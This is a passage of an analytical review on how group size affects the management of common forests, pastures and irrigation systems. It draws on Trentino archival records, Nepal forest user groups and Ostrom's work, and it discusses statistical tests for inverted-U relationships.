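| Bardhan, Tamil Nadu | 53 | Maintenance, rule-keeping, conflict | Less cooperation | None reported |
| Dayton-Johnson, Mexico | 123 | Maintenance | Worse with more communities | None reported |
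| Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, Rajasthan and Karnataka | 158 | Having an organisation; joint maintenance | Organisation likelier with more land; maintenance less likely with more villages | Not tested |
| Fujita and colleagues, Philippines | 374 | Score for four joint activities | Lower | Not tested |
| Lam, Nepal | 585 | Condition, water delivery, productivity | No significant relation | None reported |

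The irrigation studies don't show the pattern found in Kumaon, where the villages that raised the most money had between 31 and 100 households. If they did, larger groups would do better in the studies at the top of the table, where many groups are below or near that range, and worse in those at the bottom. Instead, larger groups did worse in Tamil Nadu and Kerala, where the average group had about 50 households, and Lam found that they did no worse in Nepal, where the average was more than ten times as large.

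The curve for irrigation could peak at a smaller size, since farmers who take turns may need little or no guarding. If the peak were at about nine households, as in Wolong, nearly all of these groups would be past it. But then the irrigation studies could show only the decline after the peak, and that decline should appear in Nepal too.

This comparison of averages is crude because the studies measure different outcomes in different countries, and the average for Nepal is a poor guide to the many small systems in Lam's sample. A fairer test would compare the smallest groups with the middle ones, and the middle ones with the largest, within each sample. Fujita and colleagues could do this with their 42 associations, although few would be small enough to show whether a group of ten or twenty households struggles.

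## Six centuries of village commons in the Italian Alps

Most of the forest and irrigation studies looked at each group only once. Casari and Tagliapietra instead followed villages over time in Trentino, a mountainous region in northern Italy where villages held forest and pasture in common for centuries. They gathered 248 archival documents, written between 1249 and 1801, that list who attended village assemblies in 156 communities. They estimate that the average community had about 176 people, or 39 households, and that this average stayed stable while the region's population more than doubled.

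Many of the documents are *carte di regola*, charters that set out who could use the common land and how. One person from each member household, usually the father, had to attend the assembly, and a notary wrote down the names. Residents who weren't members had no right to use the commons. The lists also include 144 guards, so at least some communities appointed people to watch the land.

### Counting the members

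An attendance list leaves out the members who stayed at home. As Casari and Tagliapietra explain in *Supporting Information for Group size in social-ecological systems*, they estimated the missing members from the quorum, the share of members whose presence the notary recorded. If a notary wrote that two thirds of the members were there, he may have meant that exactly two thirds had come. He may also have meant that the meeting met the legal minimum of two thirds, in which case everyone might have been present. The researchers chose a value between these two readings. With the quorum *q* written as a fraction,

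households = attendants / [(1 + *q*)/2]

They then multiplied the result by 4.5, their estimate of the average number of persons in a household.

If 30 household heads attended a meeting with a two-thirds quorum, the community had between 30 households (if everyone came) and 45 (if only the quorum came). The formula divides 30 by 0.833, which gives 36 households, or 162 persons.

The size estimate for any one community is rough. Only 113 of the documents state a quorum, and the researchers used the average, 71 percent, for the others. Household size also varied, averaging 5.3 persons in 19 villages in 1620 and 3.5 in 25 villages in 1717, although the two figures come from different kinds of record. A community of 36 households would have 192 persons at the first average and 127 at the second. Because the researchers applied 4.5 persons per household to every century, their finding of stability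 strictly applies only to the number of households.

### How stable was the average?

Trentino had about 83,000 inhabitants in 1312, 125,000 in 1427, 206,000 in 1754 and 229,000 in 1810. The figures before 1754 are less certain, and several are based on the assumption that Trentino's share of the population of the Tyrol, the larger region around it, stayed constant.

In one of Casari and Tagliapietra's regressions, which controls for altitude and the mix of forest and pasture, average group size falls by 0.005 persons a year. That is about 3 persons over the whole period, with a margin of error of roughly 70 in either direction. A typical community that kept pace with the region's population would have grown from about 100 persons to about 275, an increase outside that margin.

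Average group size probably rose and fell over the period. For communities below 750 metres, another of the regressions gives an average of 192 persons before the Black Death of 1348, 160 from then until 1524, 216 between 1525 and 1630, and 175 afterwards. None of the later averages differs significantly from the first.

Average group size could have stayed stable without communities dividing as the population grew. The researchers counted only people with rights to the commons, so a village could double in population while its group stayed the same size, provided that newcomers never became members. Some of the documents are contracts for buying membership, so communities could control admission. The stable average may therefore reflect both the formation of new communities and limits on admission to existing ones.

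### When two groups cost less than one

Casari and Tagliapietra's model of splitting starts from the cost of running an organised group of *n* households. Part of the cost, *F*, is the same whatever the group's size. The rest rises faster than the number of households, and in their simple example it is *n*². One group costs *F* + *n*², while two groups of half the size cost

2*F* + 2(*n*/2)² = 2*F* + *n*²/2

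The two halves are cheaper when *n*²/2 is greater than *F*, which means when

*n* > √(2*F*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing the rules, keeping accounts and inspecting the land takes 800 hours a year in a community of any size. Each household also spends an hour a year on meetings and disputes for every household in the group, which adds *n*² hours for *n* households. Splitting the group in half would then save time once it had more than √1,600, or 40, households.

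| Households | Hours a year as one group | Hours a year as two halves | Hours per household as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 60 |
| 30 | 1,700 | 2,050 | 57 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 60 |
| 50 | 3,300 | 2,850 | 66 |
| 60 | 4,400 | 3,400 | 73 |

Splitting a group saves time only because meeting hours rise faster than group size. If they rose in proportion, the two halves together would spend as many hours on meetings as the single group did, and would spend the fixed 800 hours twice. Any extra work created by separation also raises the size at which splitting saves time. If the two halves had to spend 450 hours a year settling disputes between them, the group would do better to stay together until it had 50 households.

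There is also a lower limit on size, below which a group does better without a formal organisation. Without one, members overuse the commons, and the loss grows with their number. In the standard model, which is the researchers' benchmark, two users lose 11 percent of what they could have earned together, four lose 36 percent and eight lose 61 percent. In a laboratory experiment, the losses were 29, 51 and 66 percent. Because a tiny group loses less by having no rules, it may not recover the cost of writing them. Agrawal and Goyal's model of forest guards also has a fixed cost, but in that model a small village that can't pay it leaves its forest unprotected.

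Casari and Tagliapietra assume that organised groups of every size use the commons equally well, so their model predicts which group sizes will last but not which size protects a forest best. They acknowledge that this assumption does not fit every case, and cite the peak at eight or nine households in Wolong.

### Did communities drift towards 150 persons?

Fifty-six communities appear in the records more than once, which gives 92 changes from one document to the next. Casari and Tagliapietra ranked these changes by the community's starting size. In the smaller half, 73 percent of communities had stayed the same size or grown by the next document, compared with 34 percent in the larger half. (One sentence in the supplement swaps the labels "large" and "small", but its graph of the changes confirms this reading.) On average, communities below about 150 persons, or 33 households, grew, and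 those above that size shrank. They call this size the attraction point.

The drift is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it would appear even if nothing drew communities towards a particular size. If every community took a new size at random from the same range each time a notary recorded it, one in the smaller half would hold steady or grow 75 percent of the time, and one in the larger half 25 percent of the time. The observed figures are not far from these.

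Errors in the estimates produce the same effect. If 24 household heads attend one assembly and 30 the next, with a quorum of two thirds each time, the estimated population rises from 130 to 162, even though the community may have had 36 households throughout.

The position of the attraction point, at 150 persons, is also weak evidence that something limited the communities' growth. *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, Casari and Tagliapietra's summary for general readers in Atlas of Science, gives a median size of 140 persons and a mean of 176. Sizes that fluctuate at random around a stable average tend to fall back towards the middle of their range, and 150 lies between those two figures. The stability of the average is better evidence, since rising population should have made small and large communities alike grow.

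### Land and surnames

If the limit came from the work of managing a particular resource, communities with a lot of forest should differ in size from those with a lot of pasture. Casari and Tagliapietra compared 95 records from forest-rich communities with 81 from pasture-rich ones and found no significant difference. Altitude made no significant difference either. Their land figures come from an 1897 survey, but slope, soil and rainfall probably kept most land in the same use for centuries.

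They found a much stronger association between group size and the mix of surnames at the assembly. Their index is the chance that two names picked at random from the list are different, allowing the same person to be picked twice. In an assembly where half the members are called Rossi and half Bianchi, it is 0.5. An increase of 0.1 in the index went with a group about 79 people larger. Adding surname diversity to the regression raised the share of the variation in group size that it explained from under 1 percent to 21 percent.

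The researchers use the mix of surnames to indicate how much households' interests differ, and conclude that social factors matter more than ecological ones. But larger groups contain more families, so the mix of surnames may be a result of size. Part of the link between size and surname mix also comes from how the index is calculated. If everyone has a different surname, an assembly of 10 scores 0.90 and an assembly of 40 scores 0.975.

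More diverse communities were larger, which does not fit well with the idea that diversity limits group size. If households with different interests found it harder to agree, diverse communities should have split sooner and stayed smaller. The comparison of forest and pasture is good evidence against one explanation of the limit, but the surnames reveal little about what does set it.

### Two explanations for the limit

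One of Casari and Tagliapietra's two interpretations is that people can keep track of only a limited number of relationships. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. From this pattern he predicted human groups of about 150, a figure that *Energy and institution size* describes as exploratory. Dunbar later found similar sizes in human communities. Dunbar and Sosis (2018), in *Optimising human community sizes*, report that communities of 50, 150 and 500 are more common than others and last longer, but they can't explain why these numbers work so well.

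The match with Trentino is less precise than it seems. At 3.5 to 5.5 persons per household, the range the researchers used as a check, 33 households would be 116 to 182 persons. The prediction is also loose. Tagliapietra's doctoral thesis on the same communities, *A threshold hypothesis of institutional change* (2013), gives Dunbar's range as 100 to 231 persons, or 22 to 51 households, which would include many ordinary villages. *Dunbar's Number* raises the more basic objection that people manage information through culture, including their systems for naming kin, so brain size alone can't explain the size of human groups.

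The other interpretation is that decisions get harder as more people take part, even if nobody free rides. The people who drew up the charter of Arco in 1480 wrote that repeatedly gathering the whole community would be "burdensome and harmful". *Human group size puzzle* (David-Barrett, 2023) models groups whose members have to synchronise their behaviour, and finds an upper limit on size even when everyone is willing to cooperate.

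Household size could help distinguish the two explanations. If group size is limited by how many people a villager can know, the limit should apply to persons, and communities with smaller households should have more households. A community of 150 persons would have 43 households at 3.5 persons each and 28 at 5.3. If group size is limited by the difficulty of running an assembly, the limit should apply to household heads, and the number of households should be about the same whatever their size. Casari and Tagliapietra assumed 4.5 persons in every household, so their data can't distinguish the explanations. A researcher could try this test on the few villages that have a household count from around the time of an assembly, starting with the public archive of Trentino charters described on the University of Bologna's *Marco Casari* page.

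As further evidence that social limits matter, Casari and Tagliapietra list 84 entries on other commons, mostly fisheries and irrigation systems, from a library at Arizona State University. The median group has 109 users, and sizes range from 10 to 5,000. Two state-owned canal systems in the Philippines raise the average for irrigation groups from about 159 to 312. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a figure covered everyone in a settlement or only those who used the resource. The difference matters because 109 fishermen and their families make a group about three times the size of a Trentino community of 150 people.

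### Did the communities look after their land?

Martellozzo (2023), in *Collective Properties of Trentino*, reports that institutions of this kind have managed mountain land in the region since the 13th century and still do.

The records don't measure how well a community of 20 households protected its forest compared with one of 60. Tagliapietra says in his thesis that he did not observe economic outcomes and so can't make claims about efficiency. He assumes that every community harvested its commons as well as full cooperation would allow. If larger communities had managed their land better but split for some other reason, such as family quarrels, the attendance lists could look the same. The sample also leaves out any community that fell apart before it wrote anything down. So 33 households is a typical size for groups that lasted, not a turning point like those in Kumaon and Wolong.

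The case is more useful for showing what a group can do when it gets too large. Tagliapietra found that some large communities split into independent groups, while others kept one organisation and added layers to it, never more than four. The documents include contracts in which two or more communities divided common forest and pasture, so villagers could sometimes agree on a boundary. A divided forest council might fail at that step. Communities in the largest quarter also had more kinds of office-holders and other participants at their assemblies, about 4.4 on average compared with 3.5 in the middle half.

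Tagliapietra assumes that in a community with several layers, only village representatives attended the higher assemblies. A community of 99 households in three villages could then hold three meetings of 33 households each and send a few delegates to a fourth.

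## Poteete and Ostrom's review and the forests of Nepal

Some Trentino communities that grew too large for one assembly added layers instead of splitting, so how much trouble size caused depended partly on the rules a community adopted. Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom made a broader version of this point in "Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action", published in the journal *Development and Change* in 2004. They drew on studies from the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme (IFRI), a research network that Ostrom helped to found. By the late 1990s it had teams in nine countries, from Bolivia to Uganda. The teams all ask the same questions and take the same measurements, so their results are easier to compare than those of the irrigation studies.

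Poteete and Ostrom argue that researchers still disagree about group size because they define size in different ways, its effect may not be linear, and institutions can change that effect. Small groups' trust may matter more or less than larger groups' money and labour, depending on the task, the cost of monitoring and the kind of resource. Good rules can make up for what either kind of group lacks.

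### How size affects a household's decision

Ostrom (1999), in *Self-Governance and Forest Resources*, had already set out a way to trace these effects. A household compares what it would get from the forest under new rules with what it gets under the old ones. Call the difference *D*. The household then weighs *D* against three costs: the time spent agreeing on the rules (*C*1), the short-term loss from harvesting differently (*C*2) and the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep (*C*3). It gains from the change only if

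*D* > *C*1 + *C*2 + *C*3

The new rules also need the support of enough households to be adopted, which may mean a majority, everyone, or a few powerful families. The number of households is not in the formula, but it matters because it changes the gain, the costs or the number of people who have to agree.

An invented example shows how group size can help with one task and hinder another. Suppose a guard costs 800 rupees a year, meetings last three minutes for each household present, and an hour of a person's time is worth 5 rupees. Suppose also that harvesting differently costs nothing.

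| Yearly cost per household (rupees) | 20 households | 100 households | 100 households meeting in five wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the guard's wage | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Each meeting | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total with one meeting a year | 45 | 33 | 13 |
| Total with four meetings a year | 60 | 108 | 28 |

The larger village has lower costs than the smaller one if each holds one meeting a year, but higher costs if each holds four. If better protection is worth 50 rupees a year to each household, four meetings make the rules too expensive for both villages. But the larger village could hold its meetings by ward, which would cut the cost to 28 rupees plus a little for the delegates' time. The smaller village could cut its cost to 40 rupees by sharing its guard with a neighbouring village of the same size.

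Larger groups therefore have an advantage in forests with simple, settled rules. Where a forest needs frequent decisions, for instance because it yields many products in different seasons, smaller groups have the advantage unless the larger ones divide the work.

### Eighteen groups in the Middle Hills

Three of the studies Poteete and Ostrom used come from Nepal. In *Coping with Changes in Population and Forest Resources*, George Varughese compared 18 groups of forest users in the Middle Hills, the farming country below the high Himalayas. A team of five researchers spent four weeks at each site. The groups had 26 to 750 households, and their forests covered 16 to 300 hectares.

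Varughese rated each group's collective activity. Highly rated groups had rules on entry and harvesting, worked together in the forest and monitored their members. Moderately rated groups had rules but little or no monitoring. In groups with a low rating, people limited their own use of the forest without any group rules. Villagers judged whether the forest had improved, stayed the same or got worse.

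All five groups with high activity had improving forests. None of the eight groups with low or no activity did, and six had declining forests.

In Varughese's study, larger groups were more often active, although Poteete and Ostrom describe the relationship between size and collective action there as negative. By their own count, 7 of the 10 groups with more than 100 households had high collective action, compared with 3 of the 8 smaller groups. Varughese's tables give the same numbers if groups with moderate activity are included. If only high activity counts, the figures are 4 of 10 and 1 of 8. Varughese was mainly interested in population growth, and he reports no test of whether larger groups were more active.

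Poteete and Ostrom also give the range of sizes as 26 to 404 households, which leaves out Churiyamai, the largest group, with 750 households. Churiyamai had high activity, but the relationship between size and activity would still be positive without it.

Dividing the groups more finely shows where the larger ones had the advantage:

| Households | Groups | Moderate or high activity | Forest improving | Forest stable | Forest worsening |
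|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 31 to 100 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 101 to 200 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Over 200 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

(Varughese's tables disagree about the forest at Chhimkeshwari, a group of 28 households. The table above counts it as stable, which matches his totals.)

In Kumaon, villages of 31 to 100 households raised the most money. In the Middle Hills, groups of that size had no improving forests, and the four largest groups did best. If there is a turning point, it lies above the sizes Varughese could compare.

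If size made no difference, a gap as wide as 7 of 10 larger groups against 3 of 8 smaller ones would still appear by chance about 18 percent of the time. A test that uses the exact sizes gives stronger evidence. In 78 of the 105 pairs of groups with different levels of activity, the larger group was more active, and a result this strong would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time. But there were only 18 groups, and the sites were not a random sample, because aid projects and research programmes largely determined where the teams went.

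Varughese's sample has one advantage over the Kumaon records, in which every village had a forest council. He counted the people who used a forest whether or not they had organised, so his sample includes large groups that had failed to organise, such as Chunmang, with 152 households, and Chhoprak, with 106. Leaving them out would have made large groups look even better.

The ratings of the forests depend on villagers' memories, and people who had worked hard to protect a forest may have been inclined to see improvement. Varughese, in *Population and Forest Dynamics in the Hills of Nepal*, a later edition of the study, reports that researchers checked the ratings by returning to six of the sites after four years and measuring the plants. The measurements agreed with what residents and foresters had said at five sites, and differed only on the density of shrubs at the sixth. This makes the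 trends more believable, but it doesn't show that collective activity caused them, since a recovering forest also gives people more reason to meet and keep the rules.

Varughese compared the nine sites where the number of households had grown faster than average over five years with the nine where it had grown more slowly or fallen. Forests were improving at four of the faster-growing sites and worsening at three. At the other nine sites, they were improving at two and worsening at four. Growth evidently did not rule out recovery, but five years may be too short for the extra demand for wood to show.

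### How large groups coped

Raniswara, with 404 households in 11 settlements, had one of the best-known community forests in Nepal. Its users had organised seven years earlier to protect a hillside that had lost all its trees. Each ward's households weeded and protected the part of the forest nearest to them. Subcommittees did some of the main committee's work, and one of them checked whether people used timber for the purpose they had stated. The association hired more guards in busy seasons and banned political discussion at its meetings, because party quarrels were wrecking other groups.

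This is close to the third column of the invented example, where wards make meetings easy to hold while everyone shares the guard. Raniswara's association also tried to deal with outsiders by encouraging neighbouring settlements to join it or set up their own associations. People who joined would no longer need policing and would add to the labour available for patrols, and those who organised separately would have less need to cut wood in Raniswara's forest. In Agrawal and Goyal's model, more households make exclusion harder, but the association expected some new members to make it easier because they were already using the forest.

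Churiyamai had 750 households and only 85 hectares, or almost nine households per hectare. It charged fees for leaves and grass, sold deadwood, and paid two full-time guards from the proceeds. It banned grazing and the felling of live trees. The forest recovered, but some people switched to a government forest almost two hours' walk away. Some of the damage may therefore have moved there, and Varughese's rating covers only the forest that the group protected.

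Other groups failed for reasons that had little to do with the number of users. At Barbote, merchants from the nearby market had registered as members without using the forest or helping to maintain it. They outnumbered the real users on the register, so meetings could rarely reach the quorum needed to change the rules. For example, if a register lists 100 users and 110 merchants, and a rule change needs half the members present, a meeting attended by every user is still five people short. The merchants can block any change by staying away, including one that would remove them from the register.

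At Chunmang, six settlements lay near the forest and three farther away. Two of the six, led by the dominant caste, refused to join a single association of all nine. They proposed giving the three distant settlements a smaller, more degraded part of the forest, or excluding them altogether. The three rejected both ideas, and the forest stayed open to anyone. The dispute was over splitting the group, which is sometimes suggested as a solution when a group is too large. In Ostrom's terms, any coalition able to pass new rules would have included people who expected to lose from them.

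Chunmang's failure does not necessarily mean that mixed groups cooperate badly. Varughese and Ostrom studied 18 forest user groups in Nepal in *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001) and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how active a group was. Groups could overcome these differences with well-designed rules, as long as the people who controlled the decisions stood to gain from making the effort. At Chunmang, those people apparently saw more to gain from keeping the others out.

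At the other extreme, Doramba had only 26 households, but it was highly active and its forest was improving. It had four hectares of forest per household, compared with about a ninth of a hectare in Churiyamai. A small group with that much forest can close parts of it or limit the harvest without much hardship.

### Two more studies from Nepal

Ambika Gautam studied eight groups and found that the forest was in poorer condition where the group had more than 300 households. Of the measures he used, only the number of species had a curved relationship with group size.

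Neither result is strong evidence. With eight groups, any dividing line leaves four or fewer on one side. A researcher who looks at several measures can also easily find a curve by chance. With five unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false result, the chance that at least one would seem to show a curve is about 23 percent.

Gautam's result also seems to conflict with Varughese's, since the two groups in Varughese's sample with more than 300 households, Raniswara and Churiyamai, both had improving forests. Both findings can be true, because Gautam compared the condition of forests, while "improving" describes a change. Raniswara's forest was bare when the association began, so it could improve for years and still have fewer trees than the forest of a small group that had never lost its trees. To tell whether group size harms a forest, a researcher needs to know the forest's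 condition before the group took over.

Harini Nagendra and her co-authors compared 23 forests and attributed none of the differences among them to group size. This is weak evidence that size has no effect. With 23 forests, the correlation between size and forest condition must reach about 0.41 to pass the usual significance test, so size could account for about a sixth of the variation and go undetected.

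The three Nepal studies reached three different conclusions, and later work in the country did not settle the question. Regmi (2007), in *The Role of Group Heterogeneity in Collective Action*, studied irrigation and forests in Chitwan district and still described the effects of group size and of differences among users as puzzles.

### When size is a result

Clark Gibson and Tomas Koontz's comparison of two communities in southern Indiana raises a different problem. A group may be small because it failed. In both communities, which they called Maple and Oak, people had chosen to live together and held forest in common. Cooperation broke down at Oak, and the community shrank from 17 households to 7. Ostrom cited the study in 1999 as an example of how similar people can still come into serious conflict when the rules on forest access are unclear.

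Oak had become small largely because cooperation had failed. A researcher who visited only at the end would have found seven households managing their forest badly, which would have looked like evidence that small groups lack the labour to cooperate. Poteete and Ostrom conclude that group size may be as much a sign of success as a condition for it.

Suppose ten villages start with 40 households each, and cooperation fails in five of them for reasons unrelated to size, such as a corrupt official. Half the households in those five villages leave, while the other five villages gain ten households each. A survey would then find that every village of 50 households manages its forest well and every village of 20 manages it badly. Size would seem to explain the difference, even though it had no effect.

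The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A successful group may stay small because it closes its membership to protect its gains, as the Trentino communities could, while a badly run group lets everyone in. A survey would then make large groups look worse than they are. Together, the two biases could make mid-sized groups falsely appear to do best, if failed groups were either very small because people had left or very large because they had never controlled who joined.

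In Nepal, the groups' own actions partly determined their size. Raniswara recruited its neighbours. Churiyamai became a group of 750 when two rival associations merged to end a dispute over boundaries and membership. Two settlements had formed the first association, and a third had formed its own in protest. Barbote's register grew because merchants signed up.

Varughese's growth rates allow a rough check on whether recent growth could explain why the larger groups were more active. Five years earlier, Raniswara would have had about 320 households and Churiyamai nearly 600, while Thulo Sirubari and Chhoprak would drop below 100. Of the eight groups that remain above 100, six had moderate or high activity at the time of the study, compared with four of the ten smaller groups. The pattern is slightly clearer with the earlier sizes, so growth over those five years did not create it. Older growth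 might have, and so might decisions about which settlements to count as one group.

Following groups over time would help to separate cause from effect. If size affects management, groups that gain or lose members for outside reasons, such as a new road or a factory that draws workers away, should manage their forests differently afterwards. If size is mainly a result of cooperation, cooperation should change first and membership later.

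### How Ostrom's view of size changed

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) covered resources shared by groups of 50 to 15,000 people. None of the principles she drew from long-lasting institutions limits the number of users.

Ostrom's 1999 paper lists eleven attributes of resources and users that make people more likely to organise themselves. One is that the resource is physically small enough for users to know its boundaries and conditions. The number of users is not on the list, because Ostrom treats it as one of two unresolved puzzles. She offers the curve, in which mid-sized groups do best, as a working hypothesis.

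Her evidence for this was thin. She cited Agrawal's study of five villages, none of them large, and Lam's study of irrigation systems in Nepal, where group size had no significant effect. She did not say how many households a medium-sized group would have. Her 2002 handbook chapter repeated the idea and her warning against debating size by itself.

By 2004, Ostrom and Poteete had added the possibility that a group's success determines its size. They also weakened the claim of a curved relationship between size and success, saying that it appeared in at least some kinds of collective action.

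In a 2009 article in *Science*, *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems*, Ostrom included the number of users among ten variables that often affect whether people organise. She wrote that larger numbers usually make it harder to bring people together and agree on changes, but that larger groups can more easily find the labour and money for expensive tasks, such as monitoring extensive forests in India. In her account, size always matters, but its effect depends on the task and the other variables.

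This final position fits the mixed evidence better than a single curve does, but it is harder to disprove, because a difference in the task or the resource could explain a negative, positive or flat result in any one study. Testing it requires predictions made in advance, such as that larger groups do better where protection requires a paid guard and worse where it requires frequent joint decisions. Researchers can use IFRI's common questions to check such predictions across many forests.

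### Forests in many countries

The larger studies that followed focused on monitoring. In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom used data on 178 groups in 12 countries. Groups that regularly monitored their forests and punished offenders were more likely to have forests in good condition, regardless of their level of trust, how much they depended on the forest or how formally they were organised.

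Ashwini Chhatre and Agrawal reached a similar result in *Forest Commons and Local Enforcement* (2008), using IFRI data from nine countries. Forests were more likely to regenerate where local enforcement was stronger, even after they controlled for group size, forest size and the forest's value to users. Several of these factors also had significant effects, but those effects depended on the level of enforcement.

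Monitoring also explains most of the results at Varughese's sites. His ratings separate high from moderate activity mainly by whether members watched one another, and all the groups with high activity had improving forests. If larger groups do better in Nepal, it may be mostly because they can organise and pay for monitoring, as in Kumaon, where larger groups hired guards for longer.

For the same reason, the multi-country studies provide little evidence about the best group size. Chhatre and Agrawal compared forests with the same level of enforcement, so, as in Bardhan's Tamil Nadu equations, any advantage that larger groups have in paying for guards counts as an effect of enforcement, not size. A direct test would first estimate how the chance of regular monitoring changes with the number of households, and then how forest condition changes with both monitoring and the number of households.

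*Social and Ecological Synergy* (2011), by Lauren Persha, Agrawal and Chhatre, covers 84 sites across East Africa and South Asia. Forests were more likely to have both many tree species and a good supply of products for local people where those people helped make the rules. A group of any size can involve its members in rule-making, although a large one may need wards or representatives, as Raniswara did.

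Combining data from many countries makes it easier to detect a curve, but household size varies between countries. Varughese's groups averaged 6.4 persons per household, while Casari and Tagliapietra assumed 4.5 for Trentino. If the limit on cooperation applies to persons, the turning point measured in households could differ between countries, and the average across all of them might look flat.

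## How strong the evidence for a curve is

Two field studies found that mid-sized groups did best on their main measures, but the best sizes differ by a factor of about eight. In Kumaon, councils with 61 to 80 households did best. In Wolong, effort and forest cover peaked in groups of eight or nine households. Trentino's communities drifted towards about 33, a size at which groups lasted, but there is no measure of how well they looked after their land.

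| Case | Households per group | What researchers measured | Best size (households) | Could the method find a turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaon, 28 councils | 10 to 175 | Budget and meetings | 61 to 80 | Only by comparing averages, with three villages above 100 |
| Kumaon, 279 councils | Median 70 | Months of guard, rated forest condition | None found | No, straight lines only |
| Wolong, 156 households and 151 parcels | 1 to 16 | Patrol days, forest cover | 8 to 9 | Yes |
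| Trentino, 156 communities | Average 39 | Size of the group | 33 (typical, not best) | No, because there is no outcome |
| Middle Hills of Nepal, 18 groups | 26 to 750 | Joint activity, forest trend | None; the largest did best | In principle, but with few groups |
| Irrigation, Kerala and the Philippines | Averages of 48 and 374 | Maintenance and other joint work | None found | No, straight lines only |

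The gap is wider when group size is counted in people instead of households. Households in the Wolong patrol survey averaged 3.5 members, so the peak there is about 30 people. The Trentino figure is about 150. If families in Kumaon were as large as those Varughese found in the hills of Nepal, at 6.4 people, then 61 to 80 households would be roughly 390 to 510 people, about 15 times the Wolong peak.

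Counting people may be the wrong way to measure group size at Wolong, though. According to Yang and colleagues, each household sent at most one person on a patrol, so a group of nine households sent at most nine people, however large the households were.

### Does "mid-sized" mean a particular size?

The best group size was also typical for the sample in Kumaon but unusually large in Wolong. Wolong's forest peak of 8.7 households is about halfway along the range of 1 to 16, but it is one standard deviation above the average of 5.3 households per parcel. In Kumaon, the best band, 61 to 80 households, includes the median council in Agrawal and Yadama's survey, which had 70.

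"Mid-sized" only describes a group's position in a particular sample unless researchers can predict which sizes count as mid-sized before seeing the results. Agrawal and Goyal's model can predict the lower limit. In Kumaon, dividing a winter guard's wage by what medium villages paid per household gives a minimum of 26 households. Researchers could repeat this calculation with wages and payments from another region, then check whether councils below the predicted size go without guards.

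The upper end is harder to predict because the Kumaon records don't show how quickly a council loses the ability to exclude non-payers as the village grows. The model can therefore explain a peak at 70 households after researchers find it, but it could not have ruled out a peak at 150 beforehand.

### Why a significant squared term does not prove a turn

Researchers usually look for an inverted U by adding the square of group size to a regression. If its coefficient is negative and significant, and the peak falls inside the range of the data, they report an inverted U. Yang and colleagues did this in Wolong. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, argue that the criterion is too weak, because a relationship can bend without changing direction.

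Suppose each household in a Wolong-style group patrols one day a year for every household in the group, up to a maximum of six days. A household in a group of 16 then patrols as much as one in a group of six. But a quadratic (an equation with a squared term) can't rise and then stay flat, because it is symmetrical around its peak. Fitted to one group of each size from 1 to 16, it peaks at about 11 households and predicts that households in the group of 16 patrol a day less than those in the group of 11. An official who believed this prediction would break up the largest groups without increasing the time households spend on patrol.

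Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, gives the example of the logarithm, which always rises, but more and more slowly. In realistic simulations, the quadratic method wrongly classified it as U-shaped 100 percent of the time. The method can also miss a real U, even with unlimited data.

### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum's remedy is to test the slope at the smallest and the largest value in the data. With the equation

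*y* = *α* + *βx* + *γx*²

the slope at any point is *β* + 2*γx*. For an inverted U, it has to be significantly above zero at the low end and significantly below zero at the high end. Each end gets its own one-sided test, and the curve passes at the 5 percent level only if both do. The same test can take the form of a confidence interval, because the curve passes if the 90 percent interval for the turning point lies wholly inside the range of the data.

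Their example is the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In data on 29 countries, the squared term was 2.89 times its standard error, which alone would suggest a *p*-value below 0.01. But the slope among the richest countries was only 1.85 times its standard error. Since the evidence for the curve is only as strong as the evidence for its weaker end, the curve's *p*-value is about 0.03.

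The test detects a peak that lies too close to the edge of the data, but it misses the levelling-off in the patrol example. It takes the slopes from the fitted quadratic, which slopes down at 16 households even though effort doesn't. With enough data, that false decline would be statistically significant. Simonsohn therefore objects that the test is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic, which researchers can't know.

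### Drawing two lines

His alternative replaces the quadratic with two straight lines, one fitted to the smaller groups and one to the larger groups. The researcher accepts an inverted U only if the first line rises and the second falls, both significantly. The true relationship needn't consist of two straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope over its own range of group sizes.

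In the patrol example, the line for groups above six is flat, so the data fail the test for an inverted U. The invented village example at the start, where useful patrol days rise up to 50 households and then fall, passes if there are enough villages. One line rises by four days per household across villages of 10 to 50 households, and the other falls by four days per household across villages of 50 to 90.

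An important step is choosing the breakpoint, where one line stops and the other starts. Splitting the data at the quadratic's peak was the least powerful choice among those Simonsohn compared. His "Robin Hood" procedure shifts the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. The software version, *twolines*, first fits a flexible curve, then finds its highest or lowest interior point and adjusts the breakpoint from there.

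Yair Heller, a reader, found that an early version of the test gave about 20 percent false positives when results were noisier in one part of the range than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise. Council budgets in Kumaon could well have uneven noise, since a tiny village can't raise much even in its best year.

When Simonsohn applied the test to two published psychology papers that reported an inverted U, both showed a strong rise, but neither showed a fall that was close to significant. Two U-shapes in another researcher's paper passed, so the test doesn't reject every curve.

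### Which field studies would pass?

Neither Agrawal and Goyal nor Yang and colleagues ran either test. The published Wolong coefficients are detailed enough for an approximate version of Lind and Mehlum's test. That test also requires knowing how the errors in the two group-size coefficients are related. This isn't published, but comparing the forest regression with a version that leaves out the squared term gives a fair estimate.

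On that basis, the predicted gain in forest cover rises by 1.6 percentage points per extra household at a group size of one, which is 2.3 times the standard error. At 16 households it falls by 1.5 points per extra household, 1.8 times the standard error. Both ratios exceed the one-sided threshold of about 1.66, so the forest curve passes, but about as narrowly as the Kuznets curve. A similar calculation for patrol days gives a ratio of about 2.3 at the upper end, a wider margin.

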